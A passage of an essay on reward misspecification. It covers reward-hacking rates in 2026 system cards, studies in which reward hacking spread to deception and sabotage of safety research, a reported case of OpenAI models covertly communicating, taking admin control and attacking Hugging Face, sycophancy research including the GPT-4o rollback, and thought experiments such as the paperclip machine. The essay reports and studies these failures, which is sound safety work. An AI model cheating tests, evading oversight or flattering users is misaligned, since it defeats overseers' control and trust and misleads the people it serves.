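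### What the 2026 figures show

Developers now publish some reward-hacking rates in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a model. Anthropic published the card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of the card, the model cheated on 37.5 per cent of impossible coding problems, and on 20.0 per cent when its instructions discouraged hacking. The older Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45.0 per cent, and on 37.5 per cent with the discouraging instructions. On impossible tasks that required using a computer's graphical interface, Mythos Preview's rate was 13.3 per cent, and 3.8 per cent with the discouraging instructions. Opus 4.6 cheated on 24.0 per cent of those tasks, and its rate rose to 31.6 per cent with the discouraging instructions.

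These rates fell from one model to the next. Other figures from 2026 are hard to compare because they count different things. Rogero cites a finding by METR that Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of attempts at an early version of one test. He also cites a review by the coding company Cursor, which judged that one newer model had retrieved a known answer instead of working one out in 63 per cent of its successful solutions on a standard benchmark. In transcripts of real coding sessions, the research organisation Transluce classed nearly 2 per cent as flagrant or highly consequential cases of overstating success or evading review. Transluce's figure is probably the most useful for an ordinary user, and it isn't small for a tool that people use all day.

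*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested models on unseen problems in an environment from which the answers couldn't leak. Nearly every model still tried to recover the answer, mostly on the hardest problems. Zhong's team had instead found more cheating on tasks that were easier before they were made impossible. The two results are compatible, since honest work could solve Gui's easier problems but not the impossible tasks.

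Gui thinks the behaviour is a shortcut that models learned in training environments where answers did leak. Other evidence supports this explanation. On a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman that Zhao's team cites, additional reinforcement learning raised the rate of exploits from 0.6 to 13.9 per cent. If Gui is right, the developers unknowingly rewarded the agents for cheating, as the company might reward its assistant for inventing a refund policy.

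### From cheating on tests to worse things

In November 2025, Anthropic published an experiment on whether learning to reward hack affects the rest of a model's behaviour. According to Rogero's summary, learning to reward hack drastically increased deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, so someone who tested the model only by chatting with it would have missed the remaining problem. Inoculation prompting worked better. In this method, developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is allowed, so that it doesn't learn to disobey them when it hacks. Researchers don't yet understand well why this helps, and it has known gaps.

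Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) got a similar result in a larger study at Anthropic, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. They trained a model on 80 production environments that they knew to be hackable. The model became more broadly misaligned, but it appeared aligned wherever there was no clear grader.

The most serious case so far happened outside an experiment. For more than two months in 2026, according to Rogero, OpenAI's models exploited one of the company's internal systems, first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI found out when the system crashed in early July. It removed the models' access, fixed the flaws and continued training, but within days the models had found another way to communicate through the system. Soon afterwards they got out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks,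 apparently to cheat on tests.

This is much closer to the paperclip argument than the boat example is, because the models were acquiring resources, which Bostrom argued is useful for a wide range of goals. But the goal of scoring well on a test was apparently enough to produce this behavior, without anyone giving the models a worthless goal.

### Goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a much sillier failure that came from an equally sensible reward. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, meant to be playful, wise and enthusiastic about knowledge. OpenAI trained it with a reward signal that favoured answers in that style. Playful language is a fair sign of a playful personality, but in 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI later checked, the signal gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins than to other answers to the same problem.

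OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins asked OpenAI to include them in its investigation. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent and "gremlin" by 52 per cent, which didn't seem especially alarming at the time. Both creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation pointed to the Nerdy personality as the source. That personality produced only 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its "goblin" mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026.

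By then the habit had spread to answers that didn't use the personality. OpenAI says this happened because it had reused some of the model's answers as training examples, so the model kept learning from its own mentions of goblins. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It developed the same habit, and OpenAI had to suppress it with an instruction in its coding tool.

The result was silly but not immediately easy to spot. No test score dropped, and OpenAI notes that a single "little goblin" in an answer could be harmless or even charming. People noticed the word because it is so odd, and once they were suspicious they could count it. If the reward had favoured a soothing but slightly inaccurate phrase, each answer would have looked just as acceptable, and nobody would have had an odd word to search for. The flattery that made OpenAI withdraw a GPT-4o update in 2025 was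 harder to count because no single odd word marked it.

### Sorting the cases

The table puts the clearest cases in order, from the most visible failure to the least.

| Case | How plausible was the proxy? | How visible was the failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Boat race: points for racing well | Fairly. The targets lay along the course, but a boat could score without finishing | Obvious to anyone who watched the boat |
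| Lookup-table compiler: visible tests for a working program | Very. Programmers rely on tests | Obvious to anyone who read the code, but not from the visible score |
| Goblins: a style reward for a playful personality | Very. Playful language suggests a playful personality | Hard to see in one answer, easy to see in a word count |
| Database program: visible tests for a working program | Very. The tests covered the individual features | Hidden until someone tested the features together |
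| Health-care algorithm: future cost for medical need | Very. Much of the industry used it | Hidden until researchers compared the scores with medical records |

The table has no row for the paperclip machine, which would combine an implausible proxy with an obvious failure. None of these developers chose a foolish measure. The boat's reward was the weakest, and a careful look at the layout of the targets might have revealed its flaw in advance. Cost would have been much harder to object to, because the industry itself compared algorithms by how well they predicted it. By that standard, improving the program would have meant predicting cost more accurately, even though cost was the wrong thing to predict.

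Whether people noticed a failure depended mostly on whether they had a second way to check the result. They could watch the boat, but they needed hidden tests to find the fault in the database program and a separate measure of illness to find the one in the health-care algorithm. The table probably makes failures look easier to notice than they usually are, because it includes only those that someone found. Obermeyer's team needed the health-care algorithm's scores, its training target and the patients' medical records, and companies that sell such algorithms rarely let outsiders see all three.

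## Why did sycophancy pass the tests?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or please users even when this makes its answers less accurate or harms their interests. It is the clearest case of a misspecification that looks like success. People's approval of an assistant's answers is a sensible proxy for usefulness, but people also like hearing that they are right. An assistant that tells them so can score well both in training and when its developers ask users what they think of it.

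### How preferences come to reward agreement

A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, and its scores are then used to train an assistant. If people prefer answers that agree with them, the assistant can learn to agree too, even though nobody asked for flattery. Suppose that when two answers are otherwise equal, people choose the one that agrees with them 55% of the time. The reward model learns to score agreement slightly higher, and a system that always sends the higher-scoring answer will then send the one that agrees every time.

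Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this kind of tilt in 15,000 comparisons from a dataset of Anthropic's. GPT-4 labelled each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or closer to the user's views. The team then estimated how much each feature mattered:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(Σ αᵢφᵢ)

Here φᵢ is 1 if answer A has more of feature i, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they have the same amount. The weight αᵢ measures how much people care about the feature, and σ turns the total into a probability. This formula correctly predicted 71.3 per cent of the choices in data not used to fit it, about as well as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. No single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest features, although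 people also favoured truthful answers.

The same team tested how often a convincing sycophantic answer would be preferred to a correction. They collected 266 misconceptions, sorted them into eight levels of difficulty, and imagined a user who states one and asks for a comment. The reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above a correction with no explanation 95 per cent of the time. It usually gave a higher score to a correction that explained the mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer scored higher 45 per cent of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to choose the correction with an explanation, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

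These figures indicate what a hard search for a high score can find. They don't measure how often flattery is preferred in ordinary use, because the team had picked each sycophantic answer as the best of 4,096 attempts. Optimisation also didn't make every kind of sycophancy worse. Some kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but they were already present when it began, so earlier stages of training probably contributed too.

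Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, surveyed 106 experts, and 88.7 per cent agreed that learning from preferences is the primary cause of sycophancy. The evidence may be weaker than that consensus suggests. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three preference datasets and separated agreement with valid claims from agreement with claims that should have been corrected. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, but only by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between models, and 1.5 in a dataset from annotators in five countries. Much of this preference arose where the user had a valid point. However, when Chatbot Arena users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points.

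People judge well when they reward an assistant for agreeing with true claims, but the reward model may learn only that agreement earns a high score, and so reward agreement with false claims too. Bhattacharjee's team raised this possibility but did not train a model on the data to test it.

They trained a small model using another model as the judge. They asked Claude Opus to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. Supportiveness is a reasonable thing to ask of an assistant, but the criteria for it rewarded answers that "validate their views", and those for social harmony favoured avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". After training on criteria that emphasised 20 such values, the model agreed inappropriately 39.9 per cent of the time, compared with 36.9 per cent after training on criteria that emphasised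 their opposites. The effect is small, and the team had chosen the 20 values because they seemed likely to produce it.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind it, and had to withdraw the update within days. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April), OpenAI said the model's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous" because the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI's follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May), describes the training and testing in more detail.

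OpenAI trains its models against several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included more recent data and changes to the use of memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

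Changes that each pass testing alone can still fail when combined. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, and two changes each shift the scores by 0.6 points in favour of the flattering answer. Either change alone leaves the honest answer 0.4 points ahead, but both together put the flattering answer 0.2 points ahead, so training pushes the model towards it. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI didn't publish any measurements of how much each change contributed.

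The combined update then went through the usual checks. Offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared sets of questions, generally looked good, especially those that tested behaviour. The small number of users who tried the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. The safety evaluations mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of the evaluations they used to approve a launch tracked it.

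The only warning came from expert testers, who talk to each new model before its release. Some reported that this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh these vague impressions against favourable numbers, and it released the update because the users who had tried it liked it. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

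The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI was concerned enough to change the model's standing instructions. On Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Sycophancy passed the A/B tests because they shared a weakness with the training. OpenAI had rewarded the model partly for thumbs-up clicks, and its A/B tests also measured thumbs-up clicks, along with users' choices between answers and how they used the product. If users tended to reward flattery, it would have raised the scores in both training and testing, however many users took part. A better check would have been to challenge the model's correct answers and see whether it abandoned them, as in a test Sharma's team released in 2023.

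OpenAI discovered the problem quickly partly because the flattery was so heavy. A milder version might have stayed in place, since people don't seem to be good at noticing flattery.

### Effects on users

Early tests of sycophancy mostly checked whether a model would agree with a false statement, such as that Nice is the capital of France. A model can pass such tests and still take the user's side in every quarrel. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the ELEPHANT benchmark to measure this behaviour. The paper defines social sycophancy as excessively preserving a user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image people try to maintain in front of others.

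Researchers put 3,027 personal questions to eight models and compared the answers with ones people had written. The models offered emotional validation in 76 per cent of their answers, compared with 22 per cent for people, and accepted the user's framing of the problem in 90 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for people. The researchers also used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 42 per cent of the cases where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. One person had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch because the park had no bins, and GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable".

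In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues extended the measurements to 11 models and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. They then tested the effects of this affirmation in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In two of them, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a conflict, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's actions. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model over eight rounds of live chat. The table gives the difference a sycophantic model made, in points on a seven-point scale.

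| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Neither a neutral style nor an AI label significantly reduced these effects. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 per cent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received endorsement.

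Participants nevertheless rated the quality of the sycophantic answers about 9 to 15 per cent higher. In the first and third experiments, they also trusted the sycophantic model 6 to 9 per cent more and rated their likelihood of returning to it 13 per cent higher. A company that ran the same experiment as a product test would have released the sycophantic model.

Participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". The models rarely told people outright that they were right. In one example from Stanford (2026), a user had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model replied that these actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. That sounds like analysis, so a user might not recognise it as flattery.

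The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so some of the difference may come from criticism. They measured people's intentions after a single session, not their later behaviour. The live chats also gave only one side of each conflict, and some participants may have been in the right. The imagined conflicts are better evidence of distorted judgement, because participants became more confident about behaviour that other people had condemned.

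### How sycophantic are current models?

Measured rates of sycophancy vary widely with the test. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages designed to elicit agreement, and the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18 to 47.88 per cent. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user raised the rate for every model, by 7 percentage points on average and by 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Companies add such profiles to make assistants more helpful, another sensible aim with an unwanted side effect.

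*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in conversations where a simulated user keeps pressing over five messages. Across 390 scenarios, the share of conversations with a sycophantic failure ranged from 26.2 per cent for Grok 4.6 to 64.4 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with GPT-6-Astra at 27.4 per cent. About a third of the failures were severe. These rates are high partly by design, because the team wrote two versions of each scenario and, where it could, kept one that had already made a model fail. But 94 per cent of the failures came after the model's first reply, so a test with one question and one answer would have missed them.

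Figures from real use are rarer. Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic data in which Claude was sycophantic in 18 per cent of conversations where the user pushed back and 9 per cent where they didn't.

Researchers may also be testing the wrong product. A review of 113 studies found that 96 per cent had mainly tested models through APIs, the interfaces that programmers use. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) used ELEPHANT's Reddit posts to compare APIs with the consumer apps for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. The apps were generally more sycophantic, and in the most extreme comparison the odds of a sycophantic answer were 7.56 times as high. The one large exception came when Klem and Peters described the same quarrel first from one side and then from the other. DeepSeek told both parties that they weren't at fault in 82.3 per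 cent of cases through the API, but in only 43 per cent in the app.

### When is agreement an error?

One question in the ELEPHANT benchmark came from someone who wanted to stop overthinking when people don't text back. GPT-4o replied that it was "completely understandable" to feel anxious, which the paper gives as an example of sycophancy. It's hard to see what the model got wrong. Cheng and colleagues also wrote that the ideal behaviour remains unclear, and that some users turn to a model because they want reassurance without friction.

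Experts disagree about such cases too. In the survey by Ye and colleagues, 94.3 per cent called sycophancy a significant problem, but they differed widely over which behaviours count. On a scale from −3 to +3, they rated unwarranted praise 1.74 on average, but a deferential tone or avoidance of criticism only 0.21. Benchmarks differ in the same way. SycEval, which tests whether models give in to a user's factual objections, ranked Gemini the most sycophantic of the models it covered, while ELEPHANT ranked Gemini the least.

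Comparing models with people doesn't settle the question, because people give different answers in different roles. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University raised methodological questions about the *Science* study in a letter, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026). In a response with the same title, Cheng and colleagues conceded that any single human baseline is imperfect, since users treat the same system as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They defended comparing AI with strangers who had no stake in the conflict, because many users see AI as similarly neutral.

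Pulipaka and colleagues objected that ELEPHANT can count appropriate warmth as a failure, so they scored sycophancy and coldness separately. They counted a reply as cold if it ignored, distorted or overrode what the user had shared. They then tried different instructions. The table shows the percentage of conversations that failed on each measure.

| Instruction | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophantic | Gemini 3.8 Flash: cold | GPT-6-Astra: sycophantic | GPT-6-Astra: cold |
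|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 64.4 | 5.5 | 27.4 | 0.9 |
| Put accuracy first | 7.4 | 41.8 | 3.1 | 15.5 |
| Be accurate and suitably warm | 24.9 | 0.9 | 8.2 | 0.9 or less |

A developer who measured only sycophancy would choose the second instruction and make Gemini cold in two conversations out of five. The third instruction avoids most of that coldness, although the team had tuned it to do well on this test.

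The user's wishes should count most when only the user is affected. Someone who wants comfort after a bad day is usually the best judge of whether to have it. But the girlfriend in Stanford's example also had a stake in what the model said, and she wasn't there to rate it. Factual mistakes are different because people who ask a question usually want the right answer, even if they would enjoy the wrong one more.

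Companies and legislators define sycophancy differently. According to Ye and colleagues, OpenAI treats it mainly as a failure to provide accurate information, while Anthropic treats it as a failure of character in someone the user trusts. A California bill, SB 1119, defines it by its effect, as behaviour likely to "subvert or impair the user's autonomy", but doesn't specify which behaviours would do that.

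After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would catch flattery that users come to regret, but a user who never learns that an apology would have saved a friendship may stay satisfied for years. A more detailed standard could also fail if developers trained on it. Pulipaka and colleagues warned against using their automatic judge as a reward model, since a system might learn to satisfy the judge's ten rules without becoming more honest or considerate.

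## When does an outlandish case tell us about the real world?

The research on sycophancy showed that a test can accurately measure a model's first reply and still mislead a developer about whole conversations. Imaginary cases carry a similar risk, because people can judge a strange case correctly and then apply that judgement to cases where it doesn't hold.

In *Internal and External Validity in Thought Experiments* (2016), the philosopher James Wilson applied two terms from experimental science to imaginary cases. A case has internal validity if it supports a clear, unbiased judgement about the point it is meant to test. It has external validity to the extent that this judgement carries over to other settings.

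A case can lack internal validity without being strange. A post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera (2005) discusses a well-known example from psychology, in which people react differently to the same outcome depending on whether they hear that 200 of 600 people will be saved or that 400 will die. Comparing cases creates a further problem when they differ in several ways at once. Most people think that the bystander in the trolley problem may throw the switch, but they condemn saving the five people by pushing a large man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. The push involves touching the victim, standing close to him and using his body as a brake, so we can't tell from their answers which of these bothers them. *Revisiting External Validity* (Bauman, McGraw and Warren, 2012) criticised trolley studies for making such comparisons.

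### Do imaginary cases have to be realistic?

Jakob Elster's *How Outlandish Can Imaginary Cases Be?* (2011) considers two arguments against using outlandish cases to test moral principles. One is that moral principles exist to guide action in this world, so cases from other worlds are irrelevant. The other is that people may not be competent to judge such cases, because their moral sense developed in familiar situations and may not work properly in a world of ray guns and invented creatures.

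In this debate, realists admit only cases that could plausibly happen, while conceivabilists admit anything people can conceive of. *The Non-Identity Problem and the Admissibility of Outlandish Thought Experiments* (Walsh, 2020) describes Elster's position. Elster treated imaginary cases mainly as a way to draw out intuitions for testing principles, though he acknowledged other uses. He judged whether a case was admissible mainly by how far it departs from what is possible.

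The argument about competence is right about some strange cases and wrong about others, as shown by two old physics examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996). Simon Stevin imagined a chain draped over two frictionless slopes that meet at the top, and asked which way it would slide. He then imagined joining its ends with more links underneath to form a loop. If the loop moved at all, it would look the same afterwards and have the same reason to move, so it would go round forever. Everybody knows that chains don't do that, so the original chain must have been in balance. The answer is correct even though nobody can build a frictionless slope. The physicist Ernst Mach thought such cases work because they draw on a store of "instinctive knowledge" from past experience.

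The Roman poet Lucretius also relied on an imagined case, but his argument failed. He imagined throwing a spear at the edge of the universe. If it flew through, there was more space beyond, and if it bounced off, there must be something beyond for it to hit. He concluded that space was infinite. The reasoning feels as solid as Stevin's, but a space can be finite without having an edge, just as a circle has a finite length but no ends. Lucretius was relying on experience of walls and fields, which is a poor guide to the universe, whereas Stevin's experience of real chains was a good guide to an ideal one. So before trusting a judgement about a strange case, we should ask what experience it rests on.

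A commenter on the *Philosophy, et cetera* post thought the problem was more with our reasoning than with our intuitions. Following the philosopher Kathleen Wilkes, he argued that a bizarre case changes some of our most basic assumptions about the world, and that these changes have too many consequences for anyone to keep track of.

### Walsh's kangaroos

Elster's other argument, about relevance, depends on what someone is trying to establish. Walsh explained this with a case from Derek Parfit, who imagined a 14-year-old girl who has a baby and gives him a bad start in life, though his life is still worth living. If she had waited a few years, she would have had a different child, so it is hard to say that she harmed this one.

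Walsh then supposed that people could reproduce as kangaroos do, by delaying the development of a fertilised embryo until conditions improve. The girl could then have waited until she was 18 to have the same boy, and he would have a much better complaint against her. Real girls can't do this, so the kangaroo case doesn't give a real child a complaint, but it does show that Parfit's puzzle depends on a biological fact that could have been different.

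Imagining people who enjoy being locked up is no use in a debate about whether a government may imprison people without trial, but they might be worth considering in a discussion of the most general principles of morality. Walsh concluded that whether a case is admissible depends on the argument around it, and that strangeness alone is no reason to reject it. A case might provide a counterexample to a universal claim, push people towards a general conclusion, or separate ideas that usually go together. For example, the magic ring in Plato's *Republic*, which makes its wearer invisible, separates people who value justice from people who merely fear getting caught.

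Walsh intended this defence to be limited. His earlier paper, *A Moderate Defence of the Use of Thought Experiments in Applied Ethics* (Walsh, 2011), covers only arguments that follow ordinary logic and recognise that practical problems depend on how the world happens to be. He also admitted that it can be hard to say what is impossible in present circumstances, and that new technology can change the answer very quickly. The *Philosophy, et cetera* post, which reports a talk by Walsh, gives meat grown from cells in a vat, which companies have since started selling, as an example of an irrelevant case, because it doesn't answer an objection to killing animals for the meat people actually eat.

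### Can odd cases make people understand less?

Even a relevant case could do harm if people spend too much time on it. Wilkenfeld (2020), in *Moral Understanding and Moral Illusions*, argued that people who ignore odd cases may understand ethics better than people who concentrate on them. He took understanding a subject to mean having a compact mental picture of it that lets one efficiently recover useful information. He also thought that moral truth is basically simple and that our intuitions track it imprecisely. If so, someone who tries to accommodate every intuition about odd cases is like a statistician who bends a curve through every stray point when a straight line would do.

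In *How to use thought experiments*, the blogger drmaciver (2021) explained why this is plausible. Any rule that handles all cases also handles the most ordinary 90 per cent of them. So the simplest rule for the ordinary cases can't be more complicated than the simplest rule for all cases, and it is often much simpler. Experts seem to rely on these simpler rules. Chess grandmasters are very good at memorising positions from real games, but no better than average at memorising random arrangements of the pieces.

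The documented alignment failures might be summarized as cases where developers reward a measure and the system raises it in ways that don't serve the measure's purpose. The racing boat, the goblins and the flattery all fit this summary. A summary based on the paperclip machine would have to add a worthless goal, enormous intelligence and the conquest of the Earth, none of which those failures involved. Yudkowsky's version of the paperclip machine doesn't fit the simpler summary, because the measure may have been fine and the machine learned to pursue a different goal.

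Drmaciver didn't think Wilkenfeld had shown that philosophers should give up weird cases. Philippa Foot used the tram case to test whether a principle was as universal as its defenders claimed, and to work out which features of a situation matter. She wasn't training anybody's judgement for everyday use, and she didn't need a verdict on every case.

Counting cases by how often they occur can also mislead, because in safety work a rare failure can matter more than all the common ones together. A pilot's picture of flying that left out crashes would be very compact and accurate on nearly every flight. Drmaciver's own answer was to stay close to real events by imagining small changes to them, as accident investigators do when they ask how a near miss could have become a crash. One could do this with the GPT-4o update by asking what would have happened if the flattery had been a little milder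 and nearly everything else had stayed the same.

### Trolleys, mice and electric shocks

Most of this debate relies on argument, but psychologists have tested whether answers to trolley problems predict what people do. In *Revisiting External Validity*, a later version of the 2012 paper, Bauman, McGraw and colleagues (2014) noted that these problems had become the most recognisable scientific examples of moral situations, but feared that the results had little external validity. Trolley problems are "amusing rather than sobering", so people may not take them seriously. They are also unlike the situations people meet in ordinary life, and may not set off the same mental processes as those situations do. Christopher Bauman told Chicago Booth, in *If trolleyology really doesn’t address what it sets out to*, that he would rather study managers deciding whom to lay off, or doctors deciding when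 to stop treating one patient and use scarce resources for others. Above all, he wanted researchers to study many situations instead of fixating on one.

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, built a real version of the trolley problem. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Make Different Moral Choices in Imagined Versus Real-Life Situations*, 192 students first answered hypothetical dilemmas online. A week or two later they came to a laboratory and found an electroshock machine connected to two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. They could shock the single mouse or let the other five be shocked. The students didn't know that the shocks were fake.

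Participants' answers to the hypothetical dilemmas didn't predict what they did, although they did predict some of what they thought and felt about the decision. A second, smaller group only imagined the mice, and they were twice as likely to say they wouldn't shock the single mouse. In this experiment, imagining the choice made people look more reluctant to do harm than they were when it was real.

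Critics questioned how much this proved. Colman, Gold and Pulford pointed out in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* that they had already compared hypothetical and real-life dilemmas, and that Bostyn's team had changed the victims to mice and the harm to an electric shock. Someone who would sacrifice one person to save five might feel differently about mice, real or hypothetical. Bialek (2019) rejected the broader conclusion that trolley studies reveal little about real moral decisions.

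Bostyn and Roets (2019) replied fairly convincingly in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* that the switch to mice can't be the whole explanation, because answers to the dilemmas did predict choices in the group that only imagined the mice, with a correlation of about 0.21. If the correlation had been as strong in the real version, there would have been at least a 97 per cent chance of detecting it. But the group that imagined the mice was small, so the 0.21 figure isn't very precise.

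A larger experiment later gave a different answer. In *Beyond Hypotheticals*, 438 people had to choose between letting two people receive a painful electric shock and giving the shock to a third. The victims were working with the researchers, and this time the shocks were real. Answers to traditional dilemmas did predict behaviour. The researchers also varied whether participants acted up close or from a distance, a difference that resembles the one between the footbridge and the switch, but this had no effect on what people did.

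People's answers to hypothetical cases probably help predict who will act when the victims are human, but help much less in predicting which details of the situation will sway them. How well an imaginary case applies to the real world therefore depends on what we conclude from it. People who imagine a trolley problem are at least predicting their own behaviour, about which they have a lifetime of evidence, whereas in the paperclip example they have to predict the behaviour of a machine unlike anything they have met.

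### What carries over from the paperclip machine?

People draw at least five conclusions from the paperclip case, and they aren't equally well supported.

**A highly capable agent can have a worthless goal.** The paperclip example works best for this claim. Paperclips stir no strong feelings, which helps the example's internal validity, and it hardly needs external validity because one possible exception is enough to refute the opposite claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a class of thought experiments, identified by the philosopher Roy Sorensen, that refute a statement by showing that something it rules out is possible. Such a refutation can work even if the example is funny, but it still needs an argument that the example is possible, such as Armstrong's about the oracle.

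*What really lives in the swamp* (2025) defends a similar use of outlandish cases in the philosophy of science. It discusses Swampman, a creature that emerges from a swamp with all the properties of an ordinary human, and argues that such cases can be informative as illustrations of scientific reasoning, but not as examples of the kinds of things scientists study. The paperclip machine likewise illustrates reasoning about goals well, though it is a poor example of an AI system.

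**Such an agent would seek resources and resist interference.** Part of this claim rests on experience as solid as Stevin's, since anybody who has tried to make a lot of something knows that money and materials help. But nobody has experience of an agent with one unlimited goal, no other concerns and no rivals, so the step from buying steel to taking over the planet lacks that support, like the spear thrown at the edge of the universe. Wilkes's worry also applies, because the usual story changes only the machine. A world able to build it would probably also contain other powerful machines, and people who had seen earlier ones misbehave.

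Real AI systems now partly resemble the one in the paperclip example. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models is evidence for a modest version of instrumental convergence. That evidence comes from the incident and would be just as strong if the paperclip example had never been proposed.

**Developers are likely to produce machines with worthless goals.** Suppose that one trained system in ten ends up with a worthless goal, or else that only one in ten million does. Someone could tell the paperclip story word for word in either world. In the standard formula for updating on evidence,

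P(common | story) / P(rare | story) = P(common) / P(rare) × P(story | common) / P(story | rare)

Here "common" and "rare" stand for the two possibilities. If the story is equally likely to be told in both cases, the last fraction is 1, and hearing the story doesn't change the odds. It should still change the mind of someone who thought such machines were impossible. To learn more than that they are possible, we need evidence about what training produces, such as experiments that reward a model for something and then check what it pursues in a different setting.

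The paperclip example can't be evidence that misaligned goals will look absurd, or about which mistakes developers make, because the writer chose the paperclips. It doesn't even have good internal validity on this question, since the factory story and Yudkowsky's version lead people to blame different things. Documented failures are a much better guide to the mistakes developers make.

**A bad goal can be hard to spot in a real system.** Hardly anyone explicitly argues otherwise, but readers can easily get the opposite impression from the paperclip story because it usually names the machine's goal in the first sentence. Developers have to infer what a system is pursuing from its behaviour, and often from the same scores they used to train it. How quickly a reader sees the problem with paperclips is therefore no guide to how quickly a hospital would see the problem with an algorithm that predicts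 cost instead of need. A reviewer who approved the algorithm because its goal was nothing like making paperclips would be making the same mistake as someone who defended imprisonment without trial by imagining people who enjoy prison.

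## How do vivid and extreme examples affect learning?

Even when an example supports a conclusion, people can still learn something else from it. Psychologists and education researchers have studied how people learn from strange and striking examples in subjects such as physics and earth science, and in memory tests with lists of sentences. None of the experiments below taught anyone about AI, so applying their results to the paperclip machine assumes that people learn about AI in much the same way.

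### The ball on the train

In physics, a teacher can check the answer to an imaginary case. Suppose a train is moving at a constant 100 miles an hour, and a claw on the ceiling, halfway along a carriage, drops a ball. Many people expect the ball to land behind the halfway point because they think it starts losing its forward motion once the claw lets go. If we ignore air resistance, it lands exactly at the halfway point. Yet most people realise that someone standing at the equator doesn't have to brace against the Earth's rotation, which carries them east at about 1,000 miles an hour.

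Bascandziev (2020), in *Inconsistencies Among Beliefs as a Basis for Learning via Thought Experiments*, tested whether questions like the second would correct mistakes about the first. In the study, 575 American adults answered four questions about dropped or launched objects, then four about forces on their own bodies, and then the first four again. One group got no help. Before the questions about their bodies, a second group read a warning to think about how their new answers related to their earlier ones. After those questions, a third group read a statement of what followed from them, for example that the floor of a moving vehicle won't slip away beneath someone who jumps.

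| Group | Correct before, out of 4 | Correct after, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 2.37 | 2.43 |
| Warning to compare answers | 2.35 | 2.75 |
| Conclusion spelled out | 2.23 | 2.61 |

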